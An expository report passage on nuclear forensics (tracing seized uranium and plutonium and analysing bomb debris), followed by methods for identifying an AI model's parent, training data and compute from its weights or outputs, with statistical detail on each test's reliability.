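Serial numbers can also identify a medical radiation source, and fingerprints or packaging can lead to the people who handled a sample. In 1997 workers found two radioactive pieces of steel in a Karlsruhe scrapyard. The pieces matched the dimensions of parts in a Russian fuel assembly, and investigators concluded that the material had probably last been under legal control at Obninsk, in Russia.

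### When signatures disagree

Hardly any single feature is enough to identify where material came from. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academy of Sciences' *The Emerging Science of Nuclear Forensics* (2013) described the work as finding the place where many signatures overlap. An Australian case shows what investigators do when signatures disagree.

In early 2009, police found uranium ore concentrate in a jar at another illegal drug laboratory. The concentrate's strontium and lead isotopes matched those of a reference sample from Mary Kathleen, a closed Australian mine, and differed from those of many other mines' products. The rare earths matched too. The jar had held Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, and dated from between 1956 and 1991.

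Two other signatures did not fit Mary Kathleen well. The thorium clock gave a production date of January 1964, give or take 233 days. The mine was working then, but the impurities suggested a later period, after it had replaced magnesia with ammonia in its processing. The grains also looked quite different from those in the reference sample. The investigators gave the impurities more weight than the date and kept Mary Kathleen as the source.

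This seems reasonable, because the lead, strontium and rare earths come mainly from the ore, which stayed the same, while grain shape and leftover thorium depend on how the mill was running at the time. The evidence for the mine is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the year.

Features that reveal one sample's origin may not work for the next. *Identification of uranium signatures relevant for nuclear safeguards and forensics* (2017) followed one batch of uranium from the ore to the finished oxide. Rare earths, age, sulphur and organic impurities helped to show its history, but the lead and strontium isotopes were inconclusive. Strontium isotopes were useful in the Australian case partly because Mary Kathleen's ratio was unusual.

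### Why states keep their libraries to themselves

Comparative signatures require a reference collection. The IAEA's *Development of a National Nuclear Forensics Library* (2018) describes how a state can organise one for the material it makes, uses or stores. The library combines reference data with experts who can interpret it, and need not be a single database. A list of serial numbers may be enough for a country with only hospital and industrial sources, but a country with reactors and fuel factories needs isotope ratios, impurities, dimensions and production dates for each batch.

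Investigators can compare a seized sample with one known item, with the range found in many items, or with a model's prediction. The IAEA warns that a sample consistent with a state's holdings did not necessarily come from that state. If ten plants could have made a material and the reference library covers only four, a match with one of the four does not rule out the six that nobody has checked. A clear mismatch is often more useful, because it can exclude a plant whatever the others produce.

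Physical samples are better than stored measurements because a laboratory can later use new instruments to measure features in them that nobody recorded earlier. The American Physical Society and AAAS working group noted that the IAEA and several national laboratories have sample archives, but that all are incomplete.

Each state decides what its library contains and whether to share any of it. States have good reasons for secrecy. The isotopic composition of weapon plutonium reveals something about how a state ran its reactors, and Russia, unlike the United States, classifies it. Companies may want to protect manufacturing details. The IAEA holds data on material under safeguards but none on weapon material, and it would need new agreements with its members before turning its safeguards records into a forensic library.

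Investigators can instead send their measurements to other governments and ask each to search its own records. This protects the data, but the only government able to recognise the material may be the one that lost it, and confirming a match would mean admitting the loss. The working group wanted states to link their databases and suggested that the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia led, could organise cooperation. *Women as a Force Multiplier for Bringing Nuclear Forensic Capabilities* (Dion, Fox and colleagues, 2024) reports that the initiative has been suspended since 2022 because of the war in Ukraine.

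### The uranium from Bulgaria and Paris

On 29 May 1999 a man driving home from Istanbul to Moldova reached the Bulgarian border at Ruse. Customs officers thought he looked nervous and found a certificate in his bag that mentioned "U235". They also found a lead container inside an air compressor in his car. It held a glass ampoule with four grams of fine black powder.

In July 2001 French police found a very similar lead container and ampoule in a car in Paris. It held half a gram of black powder, and the seller had claimed that he could supply 30 kilograms. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States analysed the Bulgarian powder and France's atomic energy commission analysed the other. Keegan and colleagues compare the results:

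| Measurement | Ruse, 1999 | Paris, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234 | 1.1762 ± 0.0035% | 1.17 ± 0.02% |
| Uranium-235 | 72.692 ± 0.027% | 72.57 ± 0.86% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.128 ± 0.020% | 12.15 ± 0.14% |
| Uranium-238 | 14.004 ± 0.026% | 14.11 ± 0.08% |
| Plutonium relative to uranium | 2.8 parts per billion | 2.2 parts per billion |
| Calculated purification date | November 1993 ± 50 days | November 1994 ± 100 days |

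The isotopes agree within the uncertainties, though for uranium-238 the two ranges only just touch. The most striking feature is the very high uranium-236 content. In an ordinary reactor, about one in seven uranium-235 atoms that absorb a neutron becomes uranium-236, and the others split. For every 100 uranium atoms in the powder, about 12 are uranium-236, so roughly 85 atoms of uranium-235 must have absorbed a neutron. Adding these to the 73 that remain suggests that the fuel began at about 90% uranium-235 and used up about half of it. This rough estimate assumes that nobody later mixed the uranium with another batch. Use in a reactor explains the traces of plutonium, which reprocessing would not have removed completely.

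Such an unusual composition in two similar containers is good evidence of a common origin. The purification dates suggest separate batches, one made about a year after the other. Leftover thorium could have made either date too early, but it should have shifted the dates of two portions of one well-mixed batch equally.

The laboratories therefore had strong grounds for linking the samples, but the comparison did not show which plant they came from or how much more material was missing. In June 2011 police in Moldova arrested a group trying to sell 4.4 grams of highly enriched uranium, again in a cylindrical lead container. The sellers offered up to nine kilograms more. When Keegan and colleagues wrote in 2015, nobody had published an analysis of the seized uranium, so they could not say whether it was connected to the other two samples.

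### The plutonium at Munich

A much larger amount arrived at Munich airport on 10 August 1994. *Munich*, from the American television programme Frontline's account of nuclear smuggling, describes how police arrested three men after a flight from Moscow brought in 560 grams of mixed oxide, a powder of uranium and plutonium oxides. The powder contained 122 grams of uranium and 363 grams of plutonium, and nearly all the rest would be oxygen. The plutonium made up most of the roughly 400 grams that the American Physical Society and AAAS working group counted in seizures over fifteen years.

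German police put the share of plutonium-239 in the plutonium at 87%, well below the 93.8% that the working group used as its standard for weapon plutonium. Frontline nevertheless calls the material weapons-grade. The fuel had probably stayed in a reactor longer than a weapon maker would choose, or someone had mixed plutonium from several sources. Particle analysis can help distinguish these explanations, because mixed plutonium may contain particles that differ in composition or age.

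The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Heists Show Thieves' Sophistication*, written the same month, points out that plutonium straight from a warhead would have been metal. The powder might have come from a reprocessing plant or been meant for reactor fuel. Investigators knew the route from the flight, but they could not determine from the flight or the isotopes which plant had separated the plutonium. The seizure was poor evidence of a real market because the buyer was an undercover agent. A parliamentary inquiry later revealed that Germany's foreign intelligence service had arranged and paid for the purchase.

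### What an explosion leaves behind

A nuclear explosion destroys the shapes, markings and packaging that help police trace seized material, so analysts must work with the atoms in the debris. The bomb becomes hot vapour, which cools and settles on dust and melted soil. Analysts measure fission products (the fragments of split atoms), fuel that did not split, and ordinary materials that neutrons have made radioactive.

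American scientists traced bomb debris to its origin in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August, and on 3 September an American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air. The scientists used them to calculate when the explosion had happened, and further analysis showed that the bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*.

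Fission products can be used to date an explosion because they decay at different rates. A nuclear explosion makes the isotopes zirconium-95 and zirconium-97 in nearly equal numbers. Their half-lives are 64 days and 17 hours, so the ratio of zirconium-97 to zirconium-95 halves roughly every 17 hours and falls below 1% of its starting value within five days. A laboratory can calculate the time of the explosion from the measured ratio.

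The same fragments help identify the fuel. Plutonium produces about ten times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 when the same number of atoms split. Analysts can also look for unsplit plutonium or enriched uranium, although natural uranium in the soil and uranium in other parts of the bomb complicate the measurement.

The ratio of split to unsplit atoms shows how efficiently the bomb worked. If a sample contains the remains of one split atom for every nine unsplit atoms, a tenth of the fuel split. This fraction does not depend on how much debris analysts collect, provided that the sample is representative. To estimate the yield (the energy released), analysts also need the total number of split atoms. They can check the estimate against earthquake sensor readings and blast damage. Splitting about 57 grams of material releases as much energy as a thousand tonnes of TNT.

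The working group estimated that collectors need only a billionth of the fission fragments, which is a few hundred billionths of a gram for a bomb with a yield of several thousand tonnes of TNT. Materials made radioactive by neutrons can indicate what else was in the device, and tritium or unusually fast neutrons would be evidence of fusion. Experts can then use computer models of weapons to look for designs that would have produced the same mixture. Governments that have tested weapons have an advantage because they can check their models against explosions whose fuel they knew beforehand.

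### How heat distorts the sample

The elements in the cloud condense at different times. Those with high boiling points, such as zirconium, solidify early and tend to fall nearby. More volatile elements stay in the vapour longer and are more common in particles that drift away. Because of this separation, called fractionation, a handful of fallout is not a representative sample of the bomb.

If the analyst in the earlier example counts split atoms by measuring a volatile fragment, and half of that fragment has drifted elsewhere, the sample will seem to have half a split atom for every nine unsplit ones. The estimated efficiency will then fall from 10% to about 5%. Measuring the same fallout again would not correct this. Collectors therefore take samples from several places on the ground and from the drifting cloud, and analysts compare elements that condense early with those that condense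 late. The zirconium clock largely avoids the problem because it compares two isotopes of the same element.

### How long the answers take

The American Physical Society and AAAS group expected first responders to know within an hour whether an explosion had been nuclear. Analysts would need hours to days to identify the fuel as uranium or plutonium, a week to months to determine its age and production history, and weeks to months to determine the bomb's design. The crater would be too radioactive to enter at first, and aircraft would have to reach the cloud. Laboratories would repeat their calculations as better measurements arrived.

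Even a correct early answer might leave many possible sources. In 2008 the group counted seven countries that had exploded plutonium bombs, and more than 40 with enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon. A thief could have taken the material without its owner's knowledge. During the Cold War, analysts usually knew who had exploded a bomb and wanted to learn how it worked. After a terrorist attack, they would need reference data from other countries to find out whose material it was.

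The group hoped that better forensics would discourage governments from supplying terrorists and encourage them to guard their material, but admitted that nobody could verify this. It also feared that political pressure would lead a government to accuse the wrong country before the analysis was finished, and recommended a standing panel of scientists and senior officials to explain what was known and how confidently.

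In 2008 the American national laboratories had only 35 to 50 nuclear forensic scientists, and a third to a half of them were expected to retire within 10 to 15 years. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) gave a similar warning. Its committee accepted that the United States had shown its ability on real seizures and in exercises, but did not yet consider the work an operational programme and wanted faster results with smaller uncertainties.

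In *Assessing U.S. Nuclear Forensics* (2021), a later National Academies committee reported progress. Laboratories had better techniques and fuller databases, and had shortened the timetable partly by doing some steps at the same time. But funding had stopped growing after 2016, and most areas still lacked resources. The government had not released the five-year plan due in October 2019, and was moving several forensic duties from the Department of Homeland Security to the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee expected the country's capability to decline without steadier leadership and support.

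## Can a model's parent be identified from its weights?

A laboratory can measure a seized fuel pellet very precisely but still needs reference data to work out where it came from. Similarly, an examiner with a copy of an AI model's weights has every number in the model, but can recognise the parent model only if they also have its weights. Comparing the two usually works well, even after a developer has trained the model much further.

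### Random starts and inherited weights

Most layers of a language model contain thousands of hidden units, each of which uses its own row of weights to combine the numbers from the layer below. Before pretraining, a program fills these rows with random numbers. The order of the units has no meaning, because swapping units 5 and 900, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. When two developers start from different random numbers, nothing makes unit 5 learn the same job in both models, even if both developers use the same text.

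A developer who starts from a parent model inherits its rows of weights. Further training, often called fine-tuning, usually changes them only a little, so unit 5 can still be recognised as the parent's unit 5.

Cosine similarity measures how far two rows of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical rows and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For random rows of 4,096 numbers, it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √4,096, or about 0.016. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of weights between pairs of models. It averaged 0.906 across 84 related pairs and 0.034 across 588 unrelated pairs.

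Even a model's random initialization leaves a trace. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that models started from different random seeds can be told apart by their biases before any training. After about 10 billion tokens of training, each model's biases still matched those of its own starting point.

### Testing the weights against chance

An examiner who finds a similarity of 0.3 needs to know how often unrelated models reach 0.3. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, answer this by using the fact that the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Their simplest test has four steps:

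1. Measure the distance between the weights of the two models.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model, which produces an equally valid version of it, and measure the distance again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 99 times.
4. Count how many shuffled versions are as close to the other model as the original was.

If the models are unrelated, the original order is equivalent to one more shuffle, so with 99 shuffles it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models are unrelated, and here it cannot fall below 0.01.

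A second version of the test, which needs no shuffling, pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether paired units have the same position in their layers. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely. With only 20 units, a random pairing would match all of them by position about once in 2.4 billion billion tries, and real layers have thousands of units. The test combines the results from all the layers.

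Zhu and colleagues tested whether models were related in all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. They found all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer's number format. Four models unrelated to Llama 2 gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60 when compared with it. The examiner sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold, so a threshold of 0.01 should wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs.

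As a harder check, the group trained two models on the same text, but from different random starts and in a different order. The weight test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82 at four stages of training, so it produced no false positives. This part of the experiment stopped at 18 billion tokens, far short of a full training run.

The test also clearly detected descent after heavy further training. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. For Meta's later Llama 3.1 of the same size, it gave a p-value of 0.57, which is no evidence of descent.

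Methods with a fixed cut-off do worse on such models. When Tang and colleagues counted any pair scoring above 0.5 as related, two weight-based methods found 91.7% and 93.9% of the related pairs, with no false alarms. *SELF* (2025) reports that the same two methods missed some of six descendants of Llama 2. Its own measure, based on characteristic values of the weight matrices, gave all six a distance below 13, within its cut-off of 24.

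A fixed cut-off of 0.5 is probably too strict. For random rows of 4,096 numbers, a similarity of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations above zero. Real weights are less random, so it is better to shuffle them to estimate how much similarity arises by chance.

### Reconstructing a family tree

Zhu and colleagues' test shows that two models are related but not whether one is the other's parent, child or sibling. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) tried to recover whole family trees. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, lack information about their ancestry.

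The method estimates how closely two models are related from the distance between their weights, which grows with the number of generations separating them (with a correlation of 0.99 in a tree of 21 models). It infers which model is the parent from extreme weights, which become more common during general pretraining and less common during specialised further training. It measures them with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A program then looks for the tree with the shortest total distance, with a penalty for links whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis.

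The group tested this mainly on more than 500 image-recognition models it had trained itself. Depending on the type of further training, the program recovered 83% to 100% of the links, including their direction. In a tree of five generations and 121 models, it recovered 79%. Deleting 90% of the weights (pruning) reduced accuracy by only 4%. With 99% deleted, accuracy was still 68%, compared with about 5% for guessing.

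These trees were simpler than real ones because every model had a single parent. Developers sometimes make models by merging two or more, and the group ran only a preliminary experiment on those. The group also told the program how many families there were and whether each model's training had been general or specialised. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the program made one mistake, treating version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling.

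### Comparing activations

Rows of weights are hard to compare if two models differ in size or shape. An examiner can instead feed both models the same texts and compare their activations, the numbers their units produce.

*REEF* (2024) tests whether one model descends from another using a measure called centred kernel alignment. For each model, it builds a table of how similarly the model represents every pair of texts. It then compares the two tables, which avoids having to match individual units between the models. In an early trial with Llama 2, the method clearly separated five descendants from five unrelated models.

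Tang and colleagues found that the measure can give a high similarity for unrelated data. They applied it to two sets of random numbers, each representing 200 texts and 8,192 units, and got 0.976. With so many units, the random rows in each set are nearly unrelated to one another. Each set's table of similarities therefore shows each text as similar only to itself, so the two tables look alike. A corrected formula gave 0.001.

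Even with the corrected formula, seven unrelated trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with each other. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training itself seems to make unrelated models more alike, probably because developers use similar text for similar goals. One small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba was slightly closer to a separately trained Qwen model than to its own chat version.

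Tang and colleagues then compared six methods on 56 models from seven families, which included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. The direct comparison of weights cannot handle the seven compressed models, so they ran it on the other 49. They counted a pair as related if it scored at least 0.5:

| What the method compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
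| Weights directly | 91.7% | 0% |
| Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| Activations in one layer | 100% | 100% |
| Activations for ten groups of concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| Attention patterns | 100% | 71.4% |
| Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

The paper's own method, the last one, measures how strongly each layer changes the model's internal representation of a text, how much this varies between neighbouring layers, and how far the representation has moved overall. In separate tests, it gave similarities near 1 for six descendants of Llama 2 and remained stable on heavily pruned versions, for which comparing the weights directly showed almost no similarity.

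The cut-off of 0.5 makes the other activation methods look weaker than they are. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the *REEF* method to rank candidate parents, and the right one came first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. The attention method, which compares the earlier words each model draws on, gave an average score of 0.988 for related pairs and 0.751 for unrelated ones, so a higher cut-off would remove many false alarms. However, an examiner can only choose that cut-off after measuring plenty of unrelated models. *AttnDiff* (2026), which introduced the attention method, reports similarities of at least 0.9879 for pruned descendants, but this is less impressive when unrelated models also score highly.

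The test produced no false alarms among 672 unrelated pairs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 0.45% (3 ÷ 672), even if all the pairs were independent. At that rate, an examiner who checked 10,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 45. The uncertainty is larger than this because the pairs came from only seven families.

Zhu and colleagues devised an activation test for models in which each hidden unit multiplies two signals, as in many models. The test pairs up the units of two models once using the first signal and again using the second. The two pairings agree if the models are related, but each is arbitrary if they are not. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 141 unrelated pairs of models, as they should be, and were almost zero on all the related pairs. The test also identified which layers Meta had kept when it pruned an 8-billion-weight Llama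 model to 3 billion, although Meta had also cut the number of units per layer from 14,336 to 8,192.

### When the weights are withheld

Many companies let users send prompts to a model but keep its weights private. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the model's answers. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose random prompts for which the next token is hard to predict.
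2. Count how often the suspect and the candidate parent produce the same next token.
3. Do the same for the suspect and a set of control models that are known not to be its parent.
4. Accuse the candidate only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. If the true rates were equal, the measured difference would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 ÷ 3,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A gap of 5 points would then arise by chance about once in 20,000 tries. With 500 prompts it would arise about once in 18, too often to meet the test's 5% significance level.

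Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models in two collections. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parents, and 90% to 95% of its accusations were correct. The share of correct accusations also depends on how many of the tested models really have a parent in the collection, so it is not a false-alarm rate. When the examiner named one suspected parent in advance, nearly all the accusations were correct.

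Using more prompts identified more parents but also led to more wrong accusations, because the test began to detect small similarities between models that were merely alike. Using too few controls was a much bigger problem. With only four controls, chosen at random, 55% of the accusations were correct in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, more varied one. Two coding models look suspiciously similar if all the controls are general models.

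Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *TokenPrint* how much models can resemble each other without sharing weights. They gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely tokens. Models with no documented relationship had an average overlap of 0.22. Three pairs of models trained on identical text from different starting weights averaged 0.48, while three pairs of parent and descendant averaged only 0.39.

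Those three descendants were unusual because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own model R1, so each had one model as its parent and another as its teacher. Ordinary descendants stay closer to their parents. One Qwen model, for example, had an overlap of 0.81 with its own chat version. Wu and colleagues also tried to find the parents of five DeepSeek models among 33 candidates. The right parent ranked in the top two every time but came first only once. When they removed the right parent from the list, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases.

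Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely changed its outputs only moderately. The overlap with the original was 0.92 at 8 bits per weight and 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits.

### Accidental marks

A tokenizer is the fixed list of tokens a model uses to split text. The weights include a row for each token, so a developer who continues training a parent model normally keeps the parent's list. In Wu and colleagues' collection, the lists range from about 32,000 tokens for a Mistral model to 256,000 for Google's Gemma. A matching list is a quick clue to ancestry but weak evidence, because anyone can use a public tokenizer for a new model. One DeepSeek model's tokenizer and size suggested that its parent was a general Qwen model, but the parent was a version specialised in mathematics.

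The order of the training text also leaves a mark, because a model remembers text that it saw late in training slightly better than text that it saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses this effect. The test is named after the palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain.

The developer of the suspected parent measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to passages from the parent's training text, and checks whether passages the parent saw later in training tend to get higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their text at random, so an unrelated model should show no such trend, even if it trained on the same text in another order. This solves the problem Wu and colleagues encountered with models trained on identical text.

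The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can test many passages. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard deviation from zero with 10,000 passages and about ten with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Four of the six descended from Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, the smallest size tested, and the three weakest of these four results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. One OLMo model still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, though the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

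The group also found a false declaration, probably an honest mistake. According to its documentation, one widely used Pythia model was trained on a version of the text with duplicates removed, but the order of what it had memorized matched the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

### Marks that developers plant

A developer can also mark a model before releasing it, typically by training it to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later try it on a suspect model. Like a serial number on a radiation source, the mark is useful only if someone has recorded it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a mark should survive further training without harming the model's other abilities. The paper also describes research on dishonest owners who claim someone else's model, so a developer would do well to deposit the secret prompt with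 a third party before any dispute begins.

Planted marks survive ordinary changes fairly well. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most marked models kept their marks almost perfectly after further training on general instructions or medical conversations. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a coded message over many answers, and nearly all of it remained readable after three kinds of further training. The message also remained stable after moderate pruning, though removing more of the weights did more damage. *FPEdit* (2025) reports no false alarms on any model tested. Merging a marked model with an unmarked one made the mark less likely to survive, especially when the unmarked model had a larger share of the mixture.

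### When no candidate fits

Later changes to a model can weaken its traces. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists further training, merging and distillation among the changes that make comparisons of activations less reliable. A more basic limit is that the examiner needs a candidate parent, because all these tests use comparative signatures, like the strontium ratio of an ore. The test based on training order also requires the developer to supply at least part of the ordered training text, and many developers keep theirs secret.

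If a model matches none of the known candidates, its owner may have trained it from scratch, started from a model the examiner has never seen, or distilled it from a known model. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if its training began from its own random weights.

A match could still help a verifier. If a state declares that a powerful model is a light adaptation of a published one, a match between their weights can confirm the relationship and would explain most of the model's ability without a large secret training run. If the state says it trained the model itself, the absence of a match fits that account but does not show what text or how much compute the state used. The verifier would need predictive signatures to determine those.

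## Can training data, methods and compute be read from weights?

With a copy of a model's weights, an examiner can sometimes prove that the developer trained it on a particular book. Estimating how much compute the training took is much harder, and without information from the developer the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Testing for a single text

Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probabilities a model assigns to its training text, so the simplest membership score is the average log probability the model assigns to the text's tokens.

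A raw score mostly reflects how predictable the text is, so a standard contract clause scores well in almost any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrected for this with reference models, which the examiner trains for comparison. Their method works as follows:

1. Train many reference models on different random selections from one collection, so that some train on the text in question and others do not.
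2. Score the text in every reference model.
3. Calculate the average score and its spread separately for the models that trained on the text and those that did not.
4. Score the text in the suspect model and see which group it fits better.

The result is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a finding is under one explanation as under another. Suppose the text scores −2.50 on average in models that never trained on it and −2.47 in models that did, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a score of −2.46 in the suspect model is about 6.5 times as probable if the model trained on the text as if it did not.

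For years nobody knew how well membership inference with reference models would work on language models, because training the reference models is so expensive. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text the model was not trained on. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

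With 128 reference models and realistic training, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. It rose to 0.797 when a model was trained on the same text ten times, which is rare for large models. Half the candidate texts were training texts, but 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were not. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that earlier work had overstated the method's success, and recommends using it to rank texts rather than to identify a few with certainty.

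### One document or a whole collection

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and training order of its OLMo 2 models, which made a more precise experiment possible. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the one-billion-weight model's training, replacing about 0.2% of the text segments. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The institute's own model, which had trained on the rest of the data but not on the inserted documents, served as the comparison.

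In 85.4% of the 4,832 pairs that were new to the model and inserted only once, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. The average effect was small, about 2.2% more probability per token, and it varied so much between documents that the inserted documents overlapped heavily with those left out. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the test found only 3.8% of the inserted ones, even though it could compare each document with its partner.

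How often a flag is correct depends on the share of candidates that were training texts. If one in 500 was, more than 99% of flags would be wrong. If half were, 79% would be correct. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes limiting the share of wrong identifications across a set of texts. When Banaei and colleagues applied a 5% limit of this kind to their main score, they could not identify any training documents, even when half the candidates were training texts.

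With a separate threshold for each source, the test found 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The share of papers found rose with repetition, from 6% for those inserted once to 14% for twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight times, although the groups of repeated papers had only about 100 pairs each.

The evidence is much stronger for a collection of texts. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on the set, at a 5% significance level. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model had trained on the same text in a different order, and 87 when the only reference was an earlier published version of the model.

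These numbers depend on closely matched comparison texts. Scientific papers that nobody had inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on other papers like them. This side effect was 0.042 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.023 for inserting a paper. An examiner who compared papers with unrelated texts could therefore conclude that the model had trained on papers it had never seen. The side effect might be useful evidence for a verifier who only wants to know what kind of text a developer used.

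Without a reference model, an examiner can only weakly detect which texts a model was trained on. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of the two best compares the model's score for a text with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. The AUC of some tests shifted by up to 0.42 when the training texts and comparison texts differed in other ways, such as age or vocabulary.

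### Why outsiders cannot measure the false-alarm rate

To convince a judge or an accused government that a model was trained on a particular text, the examiner must show how often the test would wrongly implicate a developer who had not used it. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the text in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders cannot find this out for a commercial model, because they do not know the rest of the training data and cannot afford to retrain the model.

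Examiners usually try to get around this by testing texts written after the model's training ended. But newer texts mention different events and people, and researchers have shown that a simple classifier can tell the old texts from the new ones without using the model, and do so better than published membership tests. Unpublished drafts of a book are not a sound comparison either, because other people quote and review the published book, and the model may have trained on the reviews.

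Zhang and colleagues do accept tests that rely on a random choice made beforehand. For example, a newspaper could attach a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model never trained on an article, the article's real number is no more likely than any other to rank highly among the billion possibilities, so the chance that it falls within the model's 1,000 most probable numbers is at most one in a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test is sound for a similar reason, because the developer had shuffled the text at random.

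Their objection applies less to a verifier who receives the developer's full training recipe. Banaei and colleagues had such a recipe, so they could measure false alarms.

### Text that a model can reproduce

Zhang and colleagues also accept evidence from extraction, or getting a model to reproduce a long passage word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

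The comparison books were published after the models' training ended. In one of them, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations was at least a trillion times less probable than the threshold. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for a long match.

The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. Yet 91% of the first Harry Potter book lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 tries, and researchers got it to produce nearly the whole book from the first few words. Only 0.38% of the novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Books3, lay in such passages. Failure to extract a book is therefore almost no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

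Extraction can identify a text but not the copy the developer used. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced Bible verses and part of a Barack Obama speech quoted in one of the books, presumably because its training data included them from other sources.

Extraction and membership inference do not detect the same texts. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts among the 1,000 texts that scored highest on membership inference, and found that even the easiest would need more than 230,000 attempts.

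### Estimating the mixture of data

A verifier may care less about whether the training data included one book than about its proportions of, say, computer code and scientific papers. The tokenizer offers a clue to these proportions. A common way to build one is to start with single characters and repeatedly join the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The finished tokenizer usually records the order of these joins, which reflects how frequent the pairs were.

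Suppose one pair makes up 9 of every 1,000 pairs in English prose and 1 in code, while a second pair makes up 3 in prose and 11 in code. If the share of code in the mixture is c, the pairs' frequencies per 1,000 are 9 − 8c and 3 + 8c. The program joins more frequent pairs earlier, so if it joined the first pair before the second, c must be below 37.5%. Thousands of joins give thousands of such limits. But these limits describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model, and many developers use someone else's tokenizer.

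Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, assumed that the examiner has the model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning and knows some of the training settings. The difference between the two sets of weights shows which direction training moved the model. Their program searches a large collection of public text for examples that would move the original model the same way.

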